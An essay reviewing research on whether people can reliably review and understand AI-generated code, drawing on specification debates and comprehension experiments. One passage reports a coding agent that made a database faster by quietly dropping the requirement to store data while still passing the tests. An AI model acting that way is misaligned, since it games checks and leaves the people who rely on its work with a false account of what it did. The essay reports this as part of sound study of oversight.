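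An older experiment may help to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that it arises partly because people mistake knowing what a part does for knowing how the part does it.

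A comment on an assertion gives the reader that kind of knowledge. The comment "Checks that some pair of numbers is closer than the threshold" is easy to understand, and a reader who understands it may feel that they understand the code too. They would discover that they don't if they had to say what the assertion does with the numbers 2.0, 2.0 and 9.0.

This is only a guess about the comments, because participants in the newer experiment didn't have to explain anything. It also doesn't fully fit the results. If any fluent explanation could create the illusion, exact comments should have raised confidence too, but Kaufman and colleagues report a clear rise only for the under-specified ones. Perhaps a comment that omits a condition leaves the reader less to reconcile with the code, so the two seem to match.

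Still, having to work through a case seems to be a good remedy. Ten more programmers thought aloud while they judged five postconditions each. In 12 of the 50 judgements they relied at least partly on intuition, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. But people may rely on intuition when a case is hard, which would produce the same pattern. When the programmers judged a postcondition incorrect, they often worked through an example that made it fail, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. They were less likely to work through an example when a postcondition looked right.

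An agent might help a reviewer more by showing how the code handles awkward inputs than by adding another paragraph of explanation. "With 2.0, 2.0 and 9.0, this check rejects the answer True" takes a few seconds to read, and anyone who knows what the function is for can see that something is wrong. This doesn't settle whether explanations can also give people a lasting understanding of a program.

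### When the specification is a program

The two errors in the `has_close_elements` assertion are easy to repair. It should compare positions instead of values, and it should apply to both possible answers:

```
assert ret == any(abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < threshold
    for i in range(len(numbers)) for j in range(i))
```

The assertion is now right in every case, but replacing `assert ret ==` with `return` turns it into the function itself. A person who can check this assertion could therefore have checked the code.

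Gabriella Gonzalez makes this objection in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). Gonzalez argues that a document precise enough to reliably generate a working program has to turn into code or something very like it, so it can't save anybody the work of being precise. Gonzalez's example is Symphony, a program for managing coding agents that OpenAI published with a specification from which an agent could supposedly build it in any language. Some of the specification is simply code. Other parts list database fields one by one, and another gives a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task (10 seconds, doubling each time, up to five minutes).

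When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs and then made no progress on the trivial task of creating an empty repository. This was one attempt by a sceptic using an agent from early 2026, and better agents may well fill gaps in the specification more sensibly. The specification is also only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation, so a reader would have much less to read if it were enough.

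The best reply is that a specification doesn't have to determine the program. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* treats a specification as picking out a set of possible programs, of which the code is one. Somebody who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres has left open whether it should be a website and whether a mile is 1.6 or 1.609 kilometres. The request is still sufficient if they would be happy with any reasonable program that fits it. A single test is also a specification in this sense, as Computer Things points out, but a test that checks only that the largest of 1, 3 and 2 is 3 is far from sufficient.

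Sorting shows how well this can work. The output has to be in order, and it has to be a permutation of the input, meaning the same items with the same number of each:

```
def sorted_correctly(before, after):
    in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(after, after[1:]))
    return in_order and Counter(before) == Counter(after)
```

A specification for sorting needs two conditions. The output must be in order, and it must be a permutation of the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets the first condition, and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second. Together the conditions rule out every wrong answer without prescribing a method. A fast method such as merge sort has to split the list, sort the pieces and merge them without losing elements at the edges, and a programmer can easily get one of those steps wrong. The specification is shorter than the code and stays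 the same if someone replaces merge sort with another method, so here it makes sense to read the specification and let a machine check the code against it.

Even this specification doesn't require the program to finish in a reasonable time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would satisfy the specification, but twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and trying them at a billion a second could take 77 years. Topos Institute's *Trustworthy Reification* (2023) makes the general point that programs which all sort accurately aren't equally useful, and that a brief specification is practical only because we trust the engineer to carry it out in a way that suits our aims.

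It is less clear how far an agent can be trusted to fill gaps in a specification. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data, and the result still passed the tests. Somebody could add that requirement to the specification in one line, but only after realising that an agent might violate it.

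A more serious difficulty is that much ordinary business software isn't like sorting or compression, which have simple goals and complicated methods. The method for computing the shop's delivery charge is trivial and all the content is in the rule, so a full specification of the charge is about as long as the function. A specification of the French railway payroll would likewise have to list every pay rate. For programs like these, the objection largely holds for complete specifications.

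Partial ones can still be useful. Two short requirements for the shop's refunds might be:

- a customer who returns an item gets back its full price;
- a customer who returns part of an order ends up paying what they would have paid for the rest alone.

Both rules sound fair. The customer who returned a £20 jumper from a £60 order got back £15.01, which breaks the first rule. But that customer has paid £44.99 in total, the price of a £40 order with delivery, so the second rule holds. The two rules are incompatible, and the owner has to choose between them. One sentence about refunds would have been enough to expose the conflict before the agent changed anything.

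Somebody has to think of that sentence, though. Osmani argues in *Comprehension Debt* (2026) that turning a specification into code involves many implicit decisions, and that requirements often emerge only as people build and use the software. Two engineers working from the same specification will produce programs that behave differently, and some of the differences will eventually matter to users. An agent makes such decisions too. If neither the owner nor the agent mentions returns, the code still determines the shop's refund policy, and the policy is written down only there.

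## What reading code finds and misses

Someone reading the code may still notice the shop's refund policy, even if it is recorded nowhere else. Researchers have measured how often readers notice faults, though almost always in code that people wrote. Careful readers with a specification and hours to work found a little over half the faults in short programs. In another experiment, nearly everyone missed a serious flaw because they were looking for something else.

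### Reading against testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared reading code with two kinds of testing. The participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. Each person checked three programs they had not written, using a different technique on each. The study's four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total. One was a version of a text formatter that Naur wrote in 1969. Another treated words of three or more letters as keywords when it should have required more than three, the same mistake as the `>=` in the shop's delivery rule.

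The readers had the program and its specification but could not run the code. They worked out what each small piece did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and only then compared that description with the specification. Functional testers chose inputs from the specification without seeing the code. Structural testers chose inputs from the code, aiming to run every statement, and saw the specification only when judging the output.

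The professionals did best by reading:

| Technique | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | 3.33 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 1.82 |

These readers found roughly 60% of a program's faults, while functional testers found about 50% and structural testers 39%. The students' results were less favourable to reading. In one group, reading did about as well as functional testing, and in the other, the techniques showed no clear difference.

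Reading did fairly well here, but under conditions that few reviewers have. The professionals spent an average of two and three-quarter hours on each program, while Cherny at Anthropic had about 18 minutes for each pull request. The testers devised their own inputs and judged the output by eye, whereas a modern project can run thousands of stored tests after every edit, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether reading would beat testing today. It does show that skilled people miss a lot even when they read slowly and have a specification.

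Across all three techniques, the professionals estimated that they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found only 50%. The code readers' estimates were the most closely related to their actual results, while the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to theirs.

### What everyday review delivers

Most companies have since replaced formal inspections with quicker reviews in pull requests. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied this kind of review at Microsoft in 2012. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing code, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition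 in an `if`. About twice as many comments suggested improvements, such as making code clearer or removing unused lines.

The 14% figure doesn't measure what share of the defects reviewers found. If programmers had submitted nearly perfect code, the 14% might include every defect. Bacchelli and Bird think a better explanation for the figure is that reviewers didn't understand the changes well enough, since the programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than anything else they hoped to get from a review. One developer who had worked at the company for more than nine years had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems.

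In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) measured how often that happens. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a code change containing two security flaws. The change put users' sensitive data into an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly.

Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, one noticed the leaked data and seven noticed MD5. The researchers asked another 41 people to look for security problems in the same change, and 19 of them found the leak and 25 found MD5. Some other participants also had a checklist, but it made no significant difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to these two flaws.

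One person who missed the leak said they were reading for structure and readability. The only uninstructed participant who caught it worked for a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Instructions can direct a reader's attention, but they can't supply this knowledge. Several people who missed MD5 even after the warning said they didn't know enough to recognise it.

It is hard to say how long the effect of such an instruction would last. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, a 2014 study of ten open-source projects, identified 413 vulnerable changes in 267,046 review requests, or about one in 650. At that rate, a reviewer who checks ten changes a day would see a vulnerable one about every 13 weeks. The true rate may be higher, since some flaws may have gone unidentified. The participants in the security experiment read their instructions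 just before a single review, and they might have been less alert by the five-hundredth.

### How a reader notices a fault

None of these experiments followed a reader's thoughts from fault to fault, but the results fit a simple account:

1. The reader forms an expectation of what the code should do. It may come from the description of the change, the name of a function, the surrounding code or their knowledge of the business.
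2. They read a line and work out what it does.
3. They compare what it does with what they expected.
4. If they notice a mismatch, they decide whether the code is wrong or they have misunderstood it.

Suppose the agent adds a function that cancels one of the shop's orders:

```
def cancel(order):
    refund(order.customer, order.total)
    order.status = "cancelled"
    send_email(order.customer, "Your order is cancelled")
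```

If the third line set the status to `"shipped"`, most readers would notice the error. They know what the status should be, and reading the line would make them check it.

But this function also has two faults that are omissions. It never puts the goods back into stock. It also never checks whether the order is already cancelled, so a customer who clicks the button twice gets two refunds. All three lines in the body do what a reader would expect. To find either fault, the reader has to think of a step that nothing in the code suggests, then notice that it's missing.

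The readers in Basili and Selby's experiment found about 56% of the faults where something was missing and 54% of those where existing code was wrong. We would expect wrong lines to be easier to find than missing ones, but the readers probably did about equally well on both because they had a specification. Someone who reads "cancelling an order returns the goods to stock" can look for the code that does it and notice its absence almost as easily as a wrong line.

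The testers' results support this explanation. Functional testers, who started from the specification, found 61% of the omissions. Structural testers, who started from the code, found 39%, and 44% of them found none in a program that contained some. The gap was much smaller for code that was wrong rather than missing, where functional testers found 54% of the faults and structural testers found 44%. Individual results varied widely, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that whether people start from the specification or the code matters more for finding omissions than whether they read or test.

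Reviewers often lack a detailed description of the code they are reviewing. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which only 26% said they always wrote one for the code they wanted reviewed. Even a good description may omit something important. The shop owner's request for free delivery on orders over £50 would help a reader catch the mistaken `>=`, but it doesn't mention refunds.

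A reader can also fail at the last step by overlooking a mismatch in plain view. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the testers failed to report about 30% of the faults that their own inputs had exposed in the program's output. An automated test avoids this because a machine compares the output with the expected result. But a test of the `cancel` function that checks only the order's status will pass no matter how many refunds the customer gets.

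### People reading AI-written code

No one seems to have published a figure for how many faults professional programmers find when they review AI-written code, but recent experiments have measured related things.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but some passages had labels naming an AI tool and the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw each labelled passage without its label, so any difference in how participants read it came from the label.

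The participants looked at code for longer when it had a label. On the most demanding passage, which had 25 lines, they spent about 15 more seconds, an increase of 60%. Many said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. They seem to have looked for longer in much the same way.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't score who found them, so their results don't show whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. That could be because looking longer helps, or because people keep looking at a fault once they have spotted it.

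The label also changed what some people looked for. Twenty of the 32 said they applied the same criteria to all the code, and the other 12 adjusted theirs. A test manager who trusted AI with logic expected poor quality rather than logical errors. A developer with less trust looked mainly for logical errors. The security experiment suggests that these two reviewers would miss different faults. The older finding that people mostly find what they are looking for probably still holds, and with AI-written code, what they look for depends partly on their beliefs about AI.

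Seven participants treated the prompt as a requirement and checked the code against it, some of them looking back and forth between the two. Attaching the agent's instructions to every pull request would take a team almost no effort and would give reviewers some of what the readers in the 1980s had.

Beginners have trouble even working out what code does. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 32 students on an introductory course short functions written by a language model and asked them to predict the output. The students succeeded on only 32.5% of the tasks. One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, so that "tab" and "cat" would become "bat" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting and returned "tab" and "cat". A student who assumed the function worked would wrongly predict "bat"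 and "tac". Zi and colleagues list automation bias, an excessive trust in automated systems, among the main difficulties. They used an older model, Code Llama, but a newer one wouldn't make the students any better at reading Python.

Programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment recognised 49% of incorrect postconditions, which is the closest thing to a detection rate for experienced people. This looks similar to the older results for code, but the tasks were too different to conclude that readers always find about half of the errors.

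### Spinellis's case that it is harder

The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis thinks that reviewing an agent's work requires a better understanding of a system than working on it unaided. The central argument of Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail.
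2. An agent's change can pass all the automatic checks whether or not the reviewer understands it.
3. So reviewers have only their own judgement to tell them whether they understand the change.
4. People are poor judges of their own understanding.
5. So reviewers will accept some changes in the mistaken belief that they understand them.

Spinellis offers no data for the first premise. It is plausible, and most programmers will remember being stuck until they understood something. But group B in Naur's story extended a compiler by hand and got it working without grasping its design. Writing code by hand seems to require enough understanding to make a program run, but not always enough to change it well.

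People who review a colleague's code have never had to pass this test either. But when a person wrote the change, at least that person had to understand the code well enough to make it work. When an agent wrote it, possibly nobody has understood the code that well, and I think this is the strongest part of the argument.

The fourth premise has the best evidence. Spinellis cites the illusion of explanatory depth and the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their performance because judging it takes the same skill. Neither finding comes from code review, but programmers have shown similar overconfidence when judging assertions, as did the NASA professionals when estimating how many faults they had found. The suggestion that junior programmers are most at risk has weaker support. Experience didn't seem to help with the assertions, although the most expert professionals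 in Basili and Selby's experiment found more faults than the others.

Evidence for automation bias comes from studies of other automated systems, in which people accepted wrong recommendations and overlooked problems that the system had not reported. The evidence for experienced programmers is mixed. The practitioners in the eye-tracking experiment gave labelled code more attention, which we wouldn't expect if they simply over-trusted it. But Khojah and colleagues also cite a study in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed that a machine had written the patch. That could be a sensible use of time if the machine didn't also write the tests.

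The remaining reason is that a language model's faults may be harder to spot than a person's. People make mistakes through lapses of attention, overload or misapplied rules, and Spinellis thinks that a reviewer who thinks differently can often catch them. A language model produces probable text, so its faulty code looks right. This argument is based on how the models work, and no measurements support it.

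*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) describes two earlier studies of AI-written code. One found that it shared common mistakes with human code and had visible oddities, such as duplicated blocks and irrelevant helper functions. The other found ten patterns of bugs unlike those in human code. Unfamiliar bugs might be harder to spot, but nobody seems to have checked.

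An agent's remaining faults are also likely to be hard to see because it edits the code until the tests pass. This removes most of the faults that make a program visibly fail and leaves the reviewer with those the tests didn't catch. The same is true of a careful human colleague's code, so this may not make an agent's faults harder to find than a colleague's. But in either case, a lack of obvious errors is only weak evidence that there are no subtle ones.

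### The case for an outside reader

Not having written the code can also be an advantage when checking it, because authors tend to see what they meant to write. A programmer who misreads "over £50" as "£50 or more" will write `>=`, and on rereading the line will find that it matches what they intended. Someone else interprets the request independently and may notice the mistake.

Safety engineers take independent checking seriously. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires someone other than the developer to do many of the checks on the most critical software, although a suitable tool can sometimes do them instead. On this view, a human reviewer is well placed to check an agent's code because the reviewer took no part in the process that led to the mistake. A second copy of the same agent would be less independent.

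But outsiders often lack the knowledge to find anything important. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. They said people who knew the code made deeper comments that were more likely to identify subtle defects, while the others tended to comment on naming and style. In interviews with Bacchelli and Bird, some developers admitted that outside their own code they looked only for obvious bugs.

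These are people's impressions of reviews, and experiments suggest that reviewers who don't know the code can do better. Everyone in Basili and Selby's study worked on programs they hadn't written, and the professionals who read the code found more than half of the faults. Braz and colleagues' participants also reviewed unfamiliar code, and around half of those told to look for security problems found each flaw. Reviewers seem able to find more than superficial problems in unfamiliar code if they have enough time and either a specification or a particular kind of fault to look for.

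However, a person could find all those faults using the program, its specification and general knowledge. Someone new to a codebase can still recognise MD5 in it. The shop's refund problem is different because it depends on code in another file, and a reader who doesn't know that the file exists has no reason to open it.

The best reviewer is therefore someone who knows the system well but didn't write the change. Bacchelli and Bird point out that if the author is the only expert on some code, nobody else can review it properly. A team whose agent has written most of a codebase may have no human expert on it. The team's members are then independent of the author, as the aviation standard requires, but they can't offer the deeper comments that the Microsoft programmers valued.

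### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about review comes from the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei generalises from such cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do the task, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check.

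This claim is about training, and it doesn't imply that reading code is easier than writing it. Wei notes that for some data-processing programs, following somebody else's code can take as long as writing your own. Tests that cover enough cases make checking quick, but preparing them takes work. Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see whether their photos load, but not whether a stranger could open the private ones.

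John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, had already argued that checking is not easier than writing in general. Writing a program that stops is easy, since one that prints "hello" will do, but Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops. The programmer can choose one easy program that works, while the checker has to deal with whatever program arrives, including one designed to mislead.

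A reviewer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. An agent will rewrite its code as often as anyone asks, so rejecting a change because it is hard to follow now takes little effort, and reviewers should probably do it more often. This doesn't help with code that is easy to follow and looks right but isn't, like the `cancel` function.

Which side is right depends on what somebody wants to know about the code:

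| Question | Which is easier? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is the delivery charge right for this £60 order? | Checking | One run gives the answer |
| Is this reported bug real? | Checking | The report can include an input that triggers it |
| Do the shares in `split` add up for every total? | Checking, if the author supplies a proof | A machine can check each step |
| Is there no way to steal customers' card details? | Often producing | The author can keep to simple, safe methods, but the checker has to consider every way in |
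| Do refunds work as the shop wants? | Neither, until somebody thinks of refunds | There is nothing yet to check against |

Finding a security hole may take an expert weeks, but once an AI system has found one and shown how to exploit it, people can usually confirm it quickly. They can therefore get a lot of help from an AI reviewer without having to trust it. But confirming a hundred bugs doesn't show that no others remain, and each repair may introduce a new fault.

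If Wei is right, agents will improve fastest at whatever tests can measure. Mistakes such as writing `>=` for `>` should then become rare sooner than ones such as forgetting about refunds, so reviewers will spend more of their time looking for the faults that are hardest to find by reading a diff.

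## Whether reading gives the understanding that writing gives

A reviewer who already knows how the shop handles refunds is much more likely to think of them when looking at a change to delivery charges. Programmers used to get much of this knowledge by writing the code. If an agent writes it, they might get the same knowledge by reading, or they might end up with something weaker. Until recently, researchers had hardly looked into this. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, looked through a catalogue of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that measured how well people understood code of their own. (Teachers of programming had asked students about their own code, mostly to see what they had learned.)

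### Hunting for changes in familiar code

Oertel and colleagues ran the closest thing so far to a direct comparison, with results from 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short Java method unaided, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The three methods remove the line break at the end of a text, turn a percentage into a grade, and calculate an invoice. The researchers randomly assigned which task each person did in which way. Participants had to revise any solution that failed the researchers' tests, and they did not know that a comprehension test would follow.

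The experimenter then put four mutations into each method a participant had produced, and five into the unseen one. A mutation might add one to a number, swap a plus for a minus, or turn an `else if` into an `if`. Participants had to find these faults by reading the code, without running it.

| | Wrote it themselves | Produced it with an AI chat | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
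| Estimated time per mutation | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Finds reported as remembered | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between tasks and between people. The gap between unseen code and the rest is large and clear. The gap between written and AI-produced code is less certain. The data are consistent with people taking anywhere from 1% to 38% less time on code they wrote themselves than on code AI produced.

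Participants took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds to produce the code with AI and 24 minutes 41 seconds to write it by hand. Searching for mutations later took them only half a minute longer in the AI-produced code than in their own. But they missed 20% of the mutations in the AI-produced code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and one missed fault in an invoice could easily take up more than the ten minutes saved by using AI.

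This design's main weakness as a test of whether authors understand their code better is that the experimenter added the faults afterwards. Each author had written a version that passed the tests, so they could find a fault by noticing that the code differed from what they remembered. A programmer who correctly wrote `>` in the shop's delivery rule may well notice if somebody later changes it to `>=`. But the experiment can't show whether authors catch their own mistakes, so it doesn't weaken the case for an outside reader.

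We can roughly estimate how much memory contributed by leaving out the mutations that people said they had found by remembering the original. People found about 76% of the remaining mutations in code they had written, 72% in code they had produced with AI, and 67% in unseen code, so they did only slightly better on code they had written. This estimate is weak because it combines averages and relies on people's reports of how they found each mutation. It could also understate the advantage of having written the code, since the mutations people found from memory may have been the easiest, leaving the hardest ones in the comparison.

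A programmer's memory of code they wrote is still useful when another person or an agent edits it. The mutation hunt closely resembles that situation, except that the participants knew there was something to find.

The AI condition also did not test careful reading. Ten of the 33 people with analysable interviews said they had checked the generated code only superficially. "Tests pass, zap, done," one said. "That's a problem for my future self." So the experiment compares writing code with having AI write it and then reading it as closely as one chooses. Participants still understood the generated code much better than the unseen method, though they had also spent about a quarter of an hour on the problem but had only read a description of the unseen method.

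### Students and the games they built

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested people on larger pieces of their own work. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and answered only questions about syntax, with examples a few lines long. Both tools used GPT-4.1, so the main difference was who wrote the code.

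Students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered twelve questions about their own code, seeing only the short extracts included in the questions. Another language model had tailored the questions to each student's files.

| Question | Agent users' score | Chatbot users' score |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 0.701 | 0.793 |
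| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 0.593 | 0.960 |
| What is this extract for? | 0.630 | 0.860 |
| What would happen if it changed in this way? | 0.741 | 0.750 |

The largest gap, 0.367, is in how well participants recognised their own code. The agent's users scored little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But both extracts did the same thing, and a person can know what code does without remembering which version was theirs. The test is also a strange one for people who never chose how the code was written. The agent's users had more to remember, too, because their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, against 83 for the others.

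The gap of 0.230 on questions about the code's purpose is more worrying, because explaining what code is for is part of understanding it. However, some of these questions needed little knowledge of the game. One was about how a CSS style rule beginning with `body` selects the parts of a page it applies to. Anyone who knows CSS can answer that, and the chatbot's users had just been practising it. Some of the gap may come from their knowledge of web programming rather than of their own code.

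There was no gap in predicting the effects of a change, which is also part of understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves.

The students then had 20 minutes to modify their games. They had to add a way to win by occupying all four corners, colour the symbols, and add a reset button. This time everybody had only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, with a difference of 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be due to chance.

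Balepur and colleagues think that two effects cancelled out. In their analysis, students who used the agent gained 0.177 from starting with a more complete game and lost 0.204 from understanding it less well. After adjustment for the quality of the first version, they no longer had any advantage in extending it. This explanation seems plausible, but the study randomized only which tool each student used, so another factor, such as diligence, could explain some of the associations with the first game's quality and the student's understanding of it. The scoring also made the second task depend on the first, because a student whose first game couldn't detect a win had to build that part before earning any points for the four-corner rule.

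The students who used the agent were therefore worse at explaining their code, about the same at predicting what it would do, and about the same at changing it when they started from a better version. These results are more mixed than the claim in the paper's subtitle that agents "harm understanding". But a team that has to keep changing a program for years will eventually lose the advantage of a better first version.

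The agent's users also knew they understood less, but they still preferred the agent. They rated their understanding lower than the chatbot's users did, and across both groups these ratings matched the test scores fairly well, unlike the confidence of the programmers who judged assertions.

### New libraries and inherited code

Three other studies are often cited alongside these two, but they didn't mainly test people on code they had produced.

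In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two exercises using Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI. The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The difference was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions, although the researchers had not planned that breakdown.

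This tests whether people learned a tool, and someone could learn Trio thoroughly without knowing why a particular program uses it the way it does. The test is still relevant to code review, because a person who doesn't know how a library works can't easily tell whether an agent has misused it.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an existing 3,818-line web application, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. The students passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. Their comprehension scores went from 52% to 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students had spent longer with the application by the second feature, which should have raised their comprehension scores, though they may also have been tired. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 out of 15 for comprehension.

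In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (2026), Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 21 students added user registration to a web shop with more than 200 files. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 0.59 for comprehension, and those without it scored 0.62. But the groups had only 11 and 10 people, and scores within each varied widely. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 0.25 to a rise of about 0.2, so the result doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one on the web game.

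These last two results may also conflict less with the others than they seem to. Most of the code in both applications was written before the students started. If writing a feature mainly teaches people about that feature, a test on the surrounding application should show little difference between students who wrote their changes and students who had AI write them. The students with the web game answered questions about code that they or their agent had just produced, and the difference between the two groups was clear.

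### What chance decided and what people chose

Many of the most quoted figures from these studies compare people who chose to use AI in different ways. Those comparisons are much weaker evidence about causes than comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

| Study | AI model or tool | What the researchers assigned | What participants chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Which task to do by hand, with AI, or not at all | How much generated code to keep |
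| Balepur and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Agent or chatbot | How to prompt the agent and review its edits |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | AI or no AI | What to ask it for |
| Qiao and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | Which feature to build with it, always second | How often to inspect the code |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | GPT-4o | AI or no AI on the first task | How far to rely on it |

Qiao and colleagues split their students into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group. The higher scorers switched from writing code to looking at it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the lower scorers. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time looking at Copilot's answers, compared with 8% for the higher scorers. Repeated inspection probably builds understanding to some extent, but understanding may also lead to more inspection. People who already understand a program know where to look next,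 while somebody who is lost may see little point in opening another file.

The same problem affects the game study. The seven students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 0.777 on comprehension, while the six who let edits through automatically averaged 0.615. The first group had also done better on a quiz about web programming before the experiment. Even so, they averaged lower on comprehension than the students who wrote the code themselves.

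Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their 21 students into three types. Three were "self-sufficient", ten understood and planned the work themselves but needed help to carry it out, and eight were "AI-steered", meaning they followed the assistant's lead. The AI-steered students averaged 0.36 for comprehension, about half what the others scored. This gap isn't strong evidence that relying on AI harms understanding, because the researchers had used the comprehension results, including students' sketches of the system, to assign the types, so the types were bound to differ in comprehension. Three of the eight AI-steered students were also in the group that had no AI, so using an assistant during the study can't explain their poor understanding of the system. Alakmeh and colleagues call the patterns descriptive and say that prior expertise was a major factor.

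### Why authors might understand more

Writing code takes longer than requesting it, involves more mistakes and leaves more to remember. Any of these could explain why people know code better when they wrote it themselves. If the reason is the extra time, people could use some of the time they save to read the code, but if it is the act of writing, reading can't fully replace writing.

Total time can't fully explain why the AI group learned less, because the two groups learning Trio took about the same time. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes of that time typing questions to the assistant or thinking about what to type.

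Shen and Tamkin attribute much of the difference to errors. Developers without AI ran into more of them and had to work out what was wrong, which would explain why the largest gap was in debugging. Five people in the mutation experiment similarly said they knew where to look for faults later because they had made mistakes while writing the code.

How people used the assistant fits this explanation up to a point. These are the average quiz scores of the Trio learners who had AI:

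| What they used the AI for | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only, writing the code and fixing errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Code first, then questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| All of the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| A little help at first, then all of the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly fixing or checking their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

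The people who kept giving their errors to the assistant took the longest and learned the least. The two who had it generate the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored highest, though they wrote very little themselves. They took four and a half minutes longer than the people who delegated everything. A result from two people is very weak evidence, and they may have been exceptional. But if a larger experiment found the same, it would be strong evidence against the idea that only writing gives understanding.

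Whether people expect to need the information later may also matter. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, on using an external aid instead of memory. The aid improved immediate performance but made people worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test beforehand, the harm almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the aid.

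The programmers hunting for mutations did not know they would be tested, and only 16% of the students with the web game had expected to modify it. Someone who will be on call when the shop's refunds fail knows they will need to understand the code to fix it, and might read an agent's code quite differently. So these experiments may exaggerate the gap for people with a reason to learn the code, but they probably describe fairly well what happens when somebody just wants to finish the task.

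A better experiment, which none of the five studies ran, would give everyone equal time. One group would write a program, and another would get it from an agent and spend the rest of the time predicting its output, explaining it and making small changes. A third could copy it out by hand. All three groups would then have to find faults that were in the code from the start.

The studies also used small tasks and models that are now old. The students with the web game worked on three files, and the mutation experiment used single methods. Three of its participants saw little or no difference at that size but expected one in larger programs. No test covered the kind of fact that the shop's refund problem depends on, such as an old decision in another part of the business.

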